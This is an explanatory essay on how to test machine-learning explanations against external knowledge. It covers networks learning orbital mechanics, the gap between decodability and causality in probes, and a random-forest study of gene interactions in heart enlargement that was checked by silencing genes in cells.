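Published papers may understate how often people consult domain knowledge. In the survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 15 said they had compared explanations with expert knowledge, a far higher share than the eight of 371 cancer imaging studies. But the sample was small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond. Some respondents may also have counted a quick check that a list of features made sense as a comparison.

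### Leaving the test to later work

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell a good one from a bad one. They want researchers to give priority to definitions, evaluation and practical use, though they do not call for a halt to new methods. They propose that authors ask five things about a paper:

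1. Does it define precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test whether the explanations are faithful to the model?
4. Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
5. Does it evaluate the explanations with people in that setting?

A paper could satisfy all five questions without comparing an explanation with domain knowledge. The pneumonia model's statement about asthma might well be an example. The second question comes closest to requiring that comparison, but whether it does depends on the claim. "This curve shows how the model uses age" and "this curve shows how age affects survival" can both be refuted, but only the second requires medical knowledge to test. Srinivas says a paper isn't bad just because it lacks some of these elements, with the possible exception of the second, and suggests that authors consider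 removing claims that aren't easily falsifiable.

The position paper is aimed mainly at methods presented as useful to doctors, developers or other users. It exempts research on the internal workings of models whose main purpose is to understand deep learning. That seems right in principle, because experiments on the network are the relevant evidence when the network itself is the subject. But it is hard to tell which papers qualify. About 19% of the papers in the survey concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, and the overall percentages include them. Moshkovitz and colleagues also criticise some of this work for looking for "concepts" inside models without defining what a concept is. The exemption should not apply when researchers say that something inside a network corresponds to something outside it, such as a biological structure, because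 that claim also needs evidence from biology.

Papers that introduce general methods have good reason to skip domain tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that an evaluation should match the contribution a paper claims, so a paper on a core method should show that it performs well across varied benchmarks. People use Grad-CAM on photographs of cats as well as on X-rays, and even a careful study with radiologists would provide little evidence of how it performs on cats. Some tests also work better without domain experts. Chang and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from curves they had chosen, so they knew the right answer exactly, which no doctor could have told them about real patients.

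Deferring the test also saves experts' time for methods that have already passed less demanding tests. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) recommends functional evaluation for early feasibility studies. However, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes that functional evaluation works best when somebody has already validated the same class of model with people.

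Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to a bolder version of this argument, that researchers should keep inventing explanation methods and let the foundations follow, as happened in deep learning. They say that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because anyone could see prediction accuracy improve. Explanation methods have no such measure, so inventing more of them may only add to the confusion.

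Postponing domain tests is reasonable only if someone eventually does them, and the obvious candidates are the researchers who apply a method to a particular field, as in the cancer and dental studies. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2016, and Al-Hammad and colleagues found it in 36 of the 61 dental studies, all from 2022 or later. The dental researchers were well placed to test whether the method worked on dental images, but most of them looked at the heat maps and judged that the highlighted areas were plausible.

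## Planetary orbits and the test for Newton's law

Planetary motion gives researchers a known answer to test explanations against. Physicists have had the correct theory for over three hundred years, apart from small corrections from general relativity, and a computer can simulate as many orbits as needed. If a network predicts orbits because it has learned how gravity works, researchers know which law to look for.

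### From ellipses to a force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse, a flattened circle with two special points called foci, and that the sun is at one focus. He also found that the square of a planet's orbital period T is proportional to the cube of a, half the long axis of its ellipse. These rules predict the planets' positions very well, but they don't explain why the orbits are ellipses, and they don't help with problems other than orbits.

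Isaac Newton supplied the reason. His law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His second law of motion adds that force equals mass times acceleration. For a circular orbit, Kepler's rule about periods then follows in a few lines. A planet of mass m that circles a much heavier sun of mass M at speed v accelerates towards it at v²/r, so

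G M m / r² = m v² / r.

The planet's mass cancels. The speed is the circumference divided by the period, 2πr/T, and substituting this gives

T² = (4π² / GM) r³.

A longer calculation produces the ellipses. Newton's theory therefore turned Kepler's laws from explainable into explained. Because the planet's mass cancels, nobody can work out a light planet's mass from its own orbit.

### Newton's formula from solar-system data

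In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tried to recover Newton's law of gravitation from real observations. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) from a NASA database, in half-hour steps from 1980 to 2013, and kept the last three years for validation.

They trained a graph network, which treats the bodies as points and every pair of bodies as a link. It predicts each body's acceleration in four steps:

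1. For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number per body, and produces an arrow.
2. The other body in the pair gets the same arrow reversed.
3. The graph network adds up all the arrows acting on a body.
4. It divides the total by that body's adjustable number.

Training adjusted the small network and the bodies' numbers together until the predicted accelerations matched the observed ones. The arrows then serve as forces and the numbers as masses.

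The researchers next applied symbolic regression, which is a search for a short equation that fits a set of numbers. A program combines variables, constants and arithmetic operations into candidate formulas, and scores each one by how much accuracy it gains for its added complexity. Lemos and colleagues ran the search on 500 examples of the small network's inputs and outputs. Of more than 100 million candidates, the best was

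**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³.

This is Newton's law in vector form. The vector **r** has length r, so the size of the force is G M₁M₂ / r². The formula also predicted the validation orbits better than the network it came from, whose forecasts began to drift after several months.

The researchers had built in a good deal of physics:

| What the researchers supplied | What the data had to settle |
|---|---|
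| Bodies act on each other in pairs, and the effects add up | How the force depends on distance |
| Newton's second law (step 4) | How the force depends on the two masses |
| Newton's third law, that forces are equal and opposite (step 2) | The masses, relative to the sun's |
| The law is the same everywhere and in every direction | The gravitational constant |

Lemos and colleagues also chose coordinates and logarithmic units that made learning easier, and gave the search program the distance r as a ready-made input. They acknowledge that the rediscovery was possible only because of such choices, so the result is weak evidence that a network can discover mechanics unaided. The network had to express its predictions as forces, so it could not have produced Kepler's ellipses instead. The researchers also knew the answer in advance, so they could tell when their method was working.

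The study is much better as a test of the formula. Astronomers know the masses, and the researchers didn't give them to the network. Its estimates were off by 9.1% on average, and by only 1.6% after the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again. As Newton's law implies, the errors were largest for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons from which to infer their masses. A formula that merely happened to fit the accelerations would probably have failed this check.

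### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a transformer with no built-in physics. Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, learn to predict the next item in a sequence. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, wrote the positions as sequences, and trained the transformer to continue them. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

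The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict forces by continuing its training on a small set of new examples. They supplied the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of the sun's eight planets and had the transformer predict the rest. The predicted forces matched the true ones poorly.

To see what law the predictions implied, they fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and ran symbolic regression on its output. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies.

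| | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The values of these three can vary by a factor of less than two, whatever the masses, whereas the true force can change by a factor of nearly 20,000 over the range of orbit sizes in the simulations.

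Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The table supports a slightly weaker claim. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each galaxy was a new sample of 1,000 of them. If the predictions follow no short formula, symbolic regression will return whatever odd expression happens to fit each sample, and the expression will change from one sample to the next. So the five equations look more like failed attempts to find a law than five separate laws.

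The researchers repeated the search with an oracle, a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression then returned Newton's law for all five samples, so the search itself was not at fault.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Force is only one quantity, and a network might fail on it for some incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed a more general test. A few examples never settle how a pattern continues, so every learning method has to favour some continuations over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. Someone who thinks in Newton's terms would favour patterns that depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, because these determine everything that happens next. Together they make up the state of the system. The probe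 checks whether a network's guesses depend on the state too:

1. Choose a theory and list the states it allows.
2. Invent a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on this dataset.
4. Record the copy's predictions for new inputs.
5. Repeat with 100 invented datasets, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

In the simplest case there are finitely many states and every output is 0 or 1. Two measures then summarise the comparison:

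- Respecting state (R-IB) is the probability that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction.
- Distinguishing state (D-IB) is 1 minus the probability that two inputs in different states get the same prediction.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* passes on Vafa's illustration of such a system, a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". The input is the list of calls, and the state is the pad where the frog ends up. Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, and each invented dataset assigns every pad a 0 or a 1 at random. Now imagine a poor learner that bases its predictions only on the last call. Over four datasets, it might predict this:

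| | right, stay (pad 2) | stay, right (pad 2) | right, right (pad 3) | right, right, stay (pad 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dataset 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dataset 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dataset 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two inputs for pad 2 get the same prediction only in datasets 3 and 4, and the same goes for pad 3. That makes 4 matches in 8 comparisons, so R-IB is 0.5. Each dataset also has four pairs of inputs from different pads, or 16 in total. Their predictions match in 12, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. Other learners would average these scores:

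| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of the pad | 1 | 0.5 |
| Uses only the last call | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always predicts 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both measures are needed because a learner that always predicts 0 matches the perfect learner on R-IB, and a random guesser matches it on D-IB. The perfect learner gets 0.5 on D-IB because two pads receive the same random output half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. With five pads, their transformer scored 0.483 for respecting state and 0.677 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.782 and 0.921. Both networks had learned to continue the frog's calls without ever producing an impossible move.

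For orbits, the invented outputs were weighted sums of the quantities in the Newtonian state. Such outputs are rarely exactly equal, so the researchers measured how close they were:

similarity of xᵢ and xⱼ = −(average over datasets of (prediction for xᵢ − prediction for xⱼ)²).

They calculated the same similarity for an oracle that had the true state, grouped the pairs of inputs by the oracle's similarity, and plotted the transformer's similarity against it. A network that generalised like the oracle would produce points along a 45-degree line. The transformer's points were far from that line. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

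### Whether a failed probe shows that the theory is missing

Newton's law is valuable because it applies to new problems, so there is a good argument that a network that can't use it on a new problem hasn't learned it. Still, the network might have failed for other reasons.

One possible explanation for the transformer's failure is missing information. In the main simulations the planets did not pull on one another, so a planet's mass did not affect its coordinates. Even someone who knew Newton's law could not have calculated the force on a planet from those coordinates, whereas the oracle had the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this in the symbolic regression test by revealing the force at two points on every test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move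 noticeably, so their masses can in principle be calculated from their paths. This transformer also did poorly, and the law it implied was F ∝ m₁ / eʳ, so missing information can't account for the whole failure.

A model may also be able to state the law but not apply it to data. The researchers gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor, although any of the models could have stated Newton's law on request.

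Results from the board game Othello also suggest caution, because the probe evidently missed something useful that a transformer had learned about the board. The transformer, which had been trained to predict Othello moves, scored no better on the probe than an untrained one (0.703 against 0.708 for respecting state, and 0.624 against 0.843 for distinguishing it). But after fine-tuning to judge which player had more tiles, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Across the different kinds of network, higher probe scores did go with better performance on such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

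A failed probe is therefore good evidence that a network does not apply the theory when it learns a new task from a few examples. It is weaker evidence that nothing inside the network corresponds to the theory, and little evidence of what the network learned instead. Vafa and colleagues also tested an alternative for Othello and found that the transformer was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. This suggests that it had learned roughly as much about the board as its original task required.

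### Coordinate bins, noise and memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for an alternative in the case of orbits and traced the failure to three design choices.

The first was how the transformer received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the earth to the sun), each about 2 million kilometres wide. A transformer treats each bin as a separate symbol and represents it by a list of numbers that are random at first. These initial numbers don't encode that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so the transformer has to learn the layout of space from the data.

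Liu and colleagues checked how well it had done so with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches some quantity. The best weighted sums matched the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit using the learned coordinates, it came out as four fuzzy clusters. In smaller experiments with waves in one dimension, the quality of the learned map depended on the number of training positions D and the number of bins V:

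1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, ten times as many bins require about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker, since calculating a force requires an accurate distance. That seems too strong. The transformer could hardly have predicted orbits so precisely without information about the planets' positions, so it probably stored them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Liu and colleagues allow for this possibility, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes more generally that a linear probe can fail even when the information is present.

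Coordinates can also be given to the network as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa's team had found that this worked less well. According to Liu and colleagues, the cause was the second design choice, training only on perfect data. When the network forecasts many steps ahead, it builds on its own slightly wrong predictions, and the errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every size of dataset they tried.

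This network still did not learn Newton's law as well as it might. The third design choice was the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. In Newton's theory two are enough. If the time step Δt is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions has to work out the bend. If it receives a hundred, it can fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve. Liu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds and used linear probes to look for the force and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. These are the approximate R² values:

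| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The short-context network is called Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between them by accuracy alone would therefore favor the network further from Newton's theory.

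These experiments were simpler than the original ones. Every orbit had a single planet and the same sun, so the networks never had to learn how the force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe on their improved networks, so it is unknown whether the short-context network would apply the force to a new task.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the 7,000 bins but varied other parts of the design, then fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces from −1 (opposite) to 1 (perfect). The plain transformer averaged 0.34, and the best design averaged 0.54. That design used positions relative to the star and extra training on how the network's internal state changes over time. So the design matters even with the bins, but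 none of the networks came near Newton's law, and each result comes from a single training run.

The study also contains a useful negative control. On one orbit, networks that had already learned from force labels scored 0.373 for direction. Replacing all of each network's arrows with their average, so that every arrow pointed the same way, gave 0.388. A moderate score for direction can therefore come from a network that has not learned that the force turns as the planet moves. (The researchers had picked this orbit after looking at the results, so it may not be typical.)

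### Reading a force from a network and showing that the network uses it

The names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" imply that each network calculates its forecasts in a particular way. The linear probes show only that someone can decode certain quantities from the network's internal numbers. This gives some reason to think the network uses those quantities, though it might not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explains that if a weighted sum can recover a quantity, later parts of the network could easily use it too.

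The R² values themselves are a reason for doubt. The force could be decoded with an R² of about 0.9 from the network that supposedly relies on ellipses, and the ellipse could be decoded about equally well from the network that supposedly relies on forces. If an R² of 0.9 does not show that a network uses a quantity, it isn't obvious that 0.999 does. In these simulations, the force depends only on the planet's position. For short time steps, it is also nearly proportional to the gap between the predicted position and a straight-line continuation. The force may therefore be decodable from a network that stores positions and forecasts, even if the network doesn't use it.

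A probe can succeed because of what the probe itself has learned. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control for this in language models, where researchers train the probe on random labels assigned to words. If the probe does well on these, it is memorising words, and its success on the real labels is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

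To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity and check whether the output changes. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a network that counts objects in pictures. They ran it on a picture with two objects and on a copy with one object removed. Then they copied the internal numbers for the object that appears in both pictures from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the network's answer changes, those numbers affect it.

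| Internal numbers for the shared object | Can a linear probe read the total count? | Does copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |

Decoding can mislead in both directions about whether the network uses the count in a given layer. In the final layers, the count was easy to read, but the network no longer used it. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count, yet copying the activations from the two-object picture made the network answer "2" for a picture with one object.

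Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a less extreme mismatch in a language model that judged whether statements were true. They started from a probe that could read the model's judgement and removed 16 internal features at a time. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% of the answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe relied on some features that affected the answers, but its weights were a poor guide to which features produced them.

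Christou and colleagues found that orbit forecasts can improve without acceleration becoming easier to decode. Adding a component that works with the distances and relative motion of the bodies cut the squared error of the forecasts by about two thirds, but the error of a linear probe for acceleration stayed at about 99% of the error from always guessing zero. Training a transformer to output the force alongside its forecasts did not reliably improve the forecasts. Their average error was higher with force training than without it, though it varied enormously between runs. Either these networks forecast orbits without calculating acceleration, or they calculate it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

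For the short-context network, an experiment like activation patching could test whether the network uses the force decoded from it, because Newton's law gives an exact prediction for the result. If the network calculates its forecast from the force, doubling that force should make the predicted path bend twice as far towards the sun at the next step. If the forecast stays the same, the force can be decoded but the network doesn't use it. Liu and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

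## Gene interactions in heart disease tested in the laboratory

Changing a number inside a network can show whether the network uses that number. To learn whether nature works the same way, researchers have to change something in nature, as a team led from Stanford and Berkeley did to test a model of why some people have heavier hearts than others.

Thickening of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, raises the risk of heart failure and sudden death. Genes partly explain why this thickness varies between people. Geneticists usually search for these genes by testing one variant (a place where people's DNA differs) at a time and assuming that the effects add up. But two variants can also interact, so that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. This interaction, called epistasis, is hard to find because 100,000 variants form about 5 billion pairs,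 and some of those will look important by chance. Researchers have often failed to replicate reported interactions.

In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) used a machine-learning model to select a few promising gene interactions, then tested some of them in heart cells. The journal version appeared in June 2025.

### Genes that share a decision path

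The model is a kind of random forest. A forest consists of hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their variants, and its prediction combines those of the trees. Basu, Kumbier and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Random Forests to detect predictive and stable high-order interactions*, adapted forests to the search for interactions. The method works like this:

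1. Grow a random forest and score each variant by how much it helps the trees make correct predictions.
2. Grow a new forest in which high-scoring variants are more likely to be available at each branch, and repeat. Wang and colleagues used three rounds of 500 trees.
3. In the last forest, search for variants that often occur on the same decision path, which is the series of branches leading from the top of a tree to a prediction.
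4. Repeat the search on resampled versions of the data, which the program makes by drawing people at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once. Wang and colleagues used 50 versions.
5. Keep only the stable interactions. In the heart study, these had to turn up in more than half of the 50 versions and pass two further checks.

Suppose a tree splits people by variant A, then splits only those who have A by variant B. In that tree, B affects the prediction only for people who have A, which is an interaction. Reweighting the forest makes such combinations easier to spot because it concentrates the paths on fewer variants.

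Two variants can share a path without interacting, because a tree also needs to branch on both when their effects add up. The method could therefore produce false positives. Sanchez and Yu (2026) report in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that the version for heart data kept these under control in simulations where all genetic effects were additive.

### A model that is right 55% of the time

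Wang and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their sample was 29,661 unrelated people of White British ancestry who had both genetic data and a heart MRI. A neural network outlined the muscle of the left ventricle on each scan. The researchers converted the muscle's volume to mass and divided it by the person's body surface area, so the outcome measured was muscle mass relative to body size, not muscle thickness.

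The researchers had about 15 million variants, far too many for the forest. They ranked the variants using two standard analyses that test each one separately, then kept the top 1,000 from each analysis, which left 1,405 after removing duplicates. This filter would probably exclude a variant that matters only in combination with another.

The researchers also simplified the outcome by training the forest to distinguish people with especially heavy ventricles from people with especially light ones, rather than to predict the exact mass. They left out everyone in between and ran the analysis three times, with the heaviest and lightest 15%, 20% and 25% of each sex.

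Even on these extreme cases, the forest was right only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Logistic regression, ordinary random forests and other common methods mostly did slightly worse. Wang and colleagues treated the result as a minimum check that the forest had picked up some real signal. The check was lenient, but an earlier analysis had failed it. The team had first tried to predict diagnoses of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle. No method beat guessing, so they abandoned that analysis without interpreting the models.

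Individual variants turned out to be too unstable to interpret. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a tree can use one almost as well as another, and the choice changes from forest to forest. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the variants by the nearest gene and scored each gene or combination of genes for each person:

score = number of trees that use the whole combination on that person's path / number of trees in the forest.

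A tree counts if the path contains at least one variant from every gene in the combination. If 40 of the 500 trees count for a person, that person's score is 0.08. The researchers then checked whether the scores differed between people with heavy and light ventricles by more than they would if the labels were shuffled. They kept results with a p-value below 0.1 in all three runs.

Six regions of DNA and three interactions between them passed. All three interactions involved CCDC141, a gene that biologists know little about. Its partners, in order of rank, were IGF1R, which affects the heart's development and metabolism; TTN, which is well known for its part in heart muscle disease; and a region near the gene TNKS. None of the variants linked to IGF1R had reached statistical significance in the one-at-a-time analyses.

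CCDC141 and TTN are neighbouring genes, so the apparent effect of one might be due to the other. Earlier researchers had assumed that CCDC141 mattered only through TTN. Wang and colleagues found that no two of the selected variants were strongly correlated (r² was always below 0.6), but an r² below 0.6 still allows considerable correlation. They could not repeat the analysis in other people, because no other large study had both heart scans and genetic data.

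### Three lists for two cardiologists

Before the experiments, the team asked experts about the results. Sanchez and Yu describe this as a blinded review by cardiovascular biologists with negative controls. Tiffany Tang, one of the study's two first authors, describes the review in the slides of a talk, *Towards reliable experimental recommendations of gene-gene interactions*. According to Tang, the experts saw three lists of genes and interactions: the forest's highest-ranked, some from the middle of the ranking, and some chosen at random. They picked the highest-ranked list.

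This is a better design than showing experts only the real results and asking whether they make sense. The radiologist who commented on the breast cancer rules is not known to have seen any deliberately bad ones. The mid-ranked list is the harder control because its genes would also have passed the first filter and might look fairly sensible.

The result is still weak evidence. The experts, Chad Weldy and Euan Ashley, both co-authored the study, and Ashley led the Stanford side. Tang calls the exercise a "red-herring test", which implies that they didn't know which list was which, but she doesn't use the word "blinded". By guessing, they would both have chosen the right list one time in nine if they chose independently, or one time in three if they decided together.

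It is also unclear what the experts recognised. The highest-ranked list presumably included TTN, which would have given any cardiologist a good reason to choose it. So the review supports the claim that the forest found genes relevant to the heart, but it provides little evidence about whether CCDC141 interacts with IGF1R. Experts could hardly have judged that from memory, since little was known about CCDC141.

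### Silencing genes in heart cells

In *Behind the Science*, a Stanford article about the research, Kay (2026) quotes Ashley as saying that the only way to show causality is to "go into cells and actually manipulate those genes." The team grew two lines of heart muscle cells from stem cells, one healthy and one from a patient with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, whose heart cells are unusually large because of a mutation in another gene, MYH7.

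The researchers added short pieces of RNA that silence a chosen gene by greatly reducing its activity. Control cells received RNA with a scrambled sequence. A pump then sent the cells through a narrow channel past a high-speed camera, and software measured each cell's size.

There were five targets: the genes CCDC141, IGF1R and TTN separately, CCDC141 together with IGF1R, and CCDC141 together with TTN. For a single gene, confirmation meant that silencing it changed the size of the cells compared with the controls. A pair had to meet a stricter condition, that silencing both genes had a different effect from the sum of the two separate effects. These are the changes in median cell size that Wang and colleagues report:

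| Silenced | Healthy cells | Cells with the MYH7 mutation |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 | no significant change | −3.2% |
| IGF1R | −6.6% | −5.3% |
| CCDC141 and IGF1R | −9.3% | −8.5% |
| CCDC141 and TTN | −5.8% | −3.3% |

In healthy cells, the result for the first pair, CCDC141 and IGF1R, matched the model. Silencing CCDC141 had no effect by itself but increased the effect of silencing IGF1R from 6.6% to 9.3%. In the diseased cells, however, the separate effects add up to 3.2 + 5.3 = 8.5%, exactly the joint effect. Wang and colleagues report a significant departure from additivity there too (p < 0.0001), but it isn't visible in the medians. For CCDC141 and TTN, the joint effect in diseased cells was almost the same as that of CCDC141 alone.

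The evidence from diseased cells is stronger for the largest cells. *Statistical Machine Learning for Reliable Hypothesis Generation in Biomedical Problems*, Tang's (2023) dissertation, reports that silencing CCDC141 and IGF1R together lowered the 90th percentile of cell size by 14.4%, much more than it lowered the median. Silencing either gene alone did not affect large cells so disproportionately. This matters medically because a treatment would need to shrink the oversized cells.

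The p-values are weaker evidence than they appear. The team measured tens of thousands of cells for most targets, enough to make even tiny differences statistically significant, but the cells came from only two to four separately grown batches, and the diseased line came from a single patient.

Sanchez and Yu report four successes out of five but don't say which target failed. It may have been CCDC141 on its own, since targeting it shrank diseased cells but had no detectable effect in healthy ones. Kay describes successful tests of every pairing of the three genes, which would include IGF1R with TTN, but the preprint and Tang's slides list only the two pairs above.

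A success rate of four in five is hard to interpret without knowing how often other genes would have passed. Tang's slides describe TTN and IGF1R as already well known to affect cell size, so at least two of the five tests had a predictable result. The scrambled RNA controls for the silencing procedure, but not for the choice of genes. To control for that, the team would have needed to silence some mid-ranked and random pairs as well, as in the expert review. If half of all random pairs of heart genes interacted in these cells, two successful pairs would be weak evidence for the forest. According to Tang, the team also combined the forest's recommendations with prior expert knowledge when choosing the targets.

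The team also compared gene activity in 177 failing human hearts removed during transplants and 136 donor hearts that could not be used. CCDC141 and TTN tended to be active together in the healthy donor hearts, but less so in the failing ones. CCDC141 and IGF1R, the pair that the forest had ranked first, did not stand out in this analysis.

### Interactions already in the literature

In an earlier study, Basu and colleagues used iterative random forests to predict which stretches of DNA switch genes on in fruit fly embryos. The predictions relied partly on where proteins called transcription factors attach to the DNA. The researchers compared 20 of the resulting pairwise interactions with the scientific literature and found that previous experiments supported 16 of them, also a success rate of 80%.

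This comparison has real advantages over the heart experiments. The sample was four times as large, and the experiments were the work of people who could not have been influenced by the forest. By the usual statistical calculation, 16 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%, while four out of five are compatible with anything from 28% to over 99%. (The range for the heart study should be even wider, because its five targets overlap.)

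A match with known results is weaker evidence than a successful prediction of a new result. Researchers who already know the answers can adjust a method until it finds them, often without meaning to. They also have some choice in what counts as a match, since published experiments rarely address exactly the same question.

The literature is also uneven, because biologists have studied some transcription factors in fly embryos for decades and are more likely to publish an interaction than the absence of one. Two well-studied factors picked at random might therefore have a good chance of matching a published interaction. Looking up random pairs in the same way would measure this chance, but Sanchez and Yu give no such figure. A pair without a match may simply not have been tested, so the remaining four interactions are not clear failures.

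A prospective test avoids these problems. Nobody had measured what happens to heart cells lacking both CCDC141 and IGF1R, so the team could not have tuned the forest to match the result. A discovery can also only be tested prospectively, because the literature has no earlier result to compare it with.

### The TRUST tiers

Sanchez and Yu propose a grading scheme with five tiers, whose initials spell TRUST. Later tiers generally require stronger evidence from outside the model, with prospective tests at the top. The table also gives their grades for iterative random forests and for generative causal testing, a method from neuroscience.

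| Tier | What it requires | Iterative random forests | Generative causal testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, and the explanation is faithful to it and useful for the task | Robust | Partial |
| 2. Rigorous epistemic grounding | Independent experts can review the explanations efficiently, with safeguards such as blinding and negative controls | Partial | Partial |
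| 3. Unifying semantic understanding | Explanations stay the same under small changes to the data and mean the same to everyone involved | Robust | Partial |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied tasks, including some where the right answer is known | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Targeted prospective validation | Explanations lead to new experiments or data collection that confirm them | Robust | Robust |

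The third tier is partly about vocabulary. A "matrix" is a table of numbers to an engineer and the surroundings of a cell to a biologist, so the two can agree on an explanation while understanding it differently.

TRUST fills a gap in Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels, where an explanation can reach the top level by helping doctors with their work even if it is medically wrong. In TRUST, usefulness alone gets an explanation only to the first tier. The fifth tier also distinguishes between methods with similar ratings on the lower tiers. For instance, a method for explaining a model of pathology reports got "partial" on the first four tiers and "unaddressed" on the fifth.

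However, nobody without a stake in the methods has assigned these grades. Bin Yu helped to develop iterative random forests and is a co-author of the heart study. Sanchez and Yu say that work on the method inspired the scheme's principles, so its good grades are unsurprising. Yu also helped to develop the other three methods that they grade, but the grading was not uniformly generous, since two of those got nothing better than "partial".

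Some of the grades for iterative random forests are debatable. Sanchez and Yu count the fruit-fly matches towards the fifth tier, which is supposed to require prospective experiments, although those experiments were already in the literature. They mark the method down on the second tier because it can produce more candidates than biologists have time to review. They do not mention that the tier requires independent experts and that the two experts in the heart study were co-authors. "Robust" on the first tier also seems high for a method whose heart model was right 55% of the time.

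### Stories written for a brain scanner

Generative causal testing builds the prospective test into the method. Its purpose is to find out what kinds of language activate each part of the brain. Researchers first train a model to predict activity in a small region from the words a person takes in, using recordings from a brain scanner. Then they do the following:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and find the short phrases for which it consistently predicts the strongest response.
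2. Have a language model summarise what these phrases have in common, such as "body parts". This summary is the hypothesis.
3. Have a language model write a coherent story full of that theme.
4. Present the story to people in a scanner and check whether the region responds as predicted.

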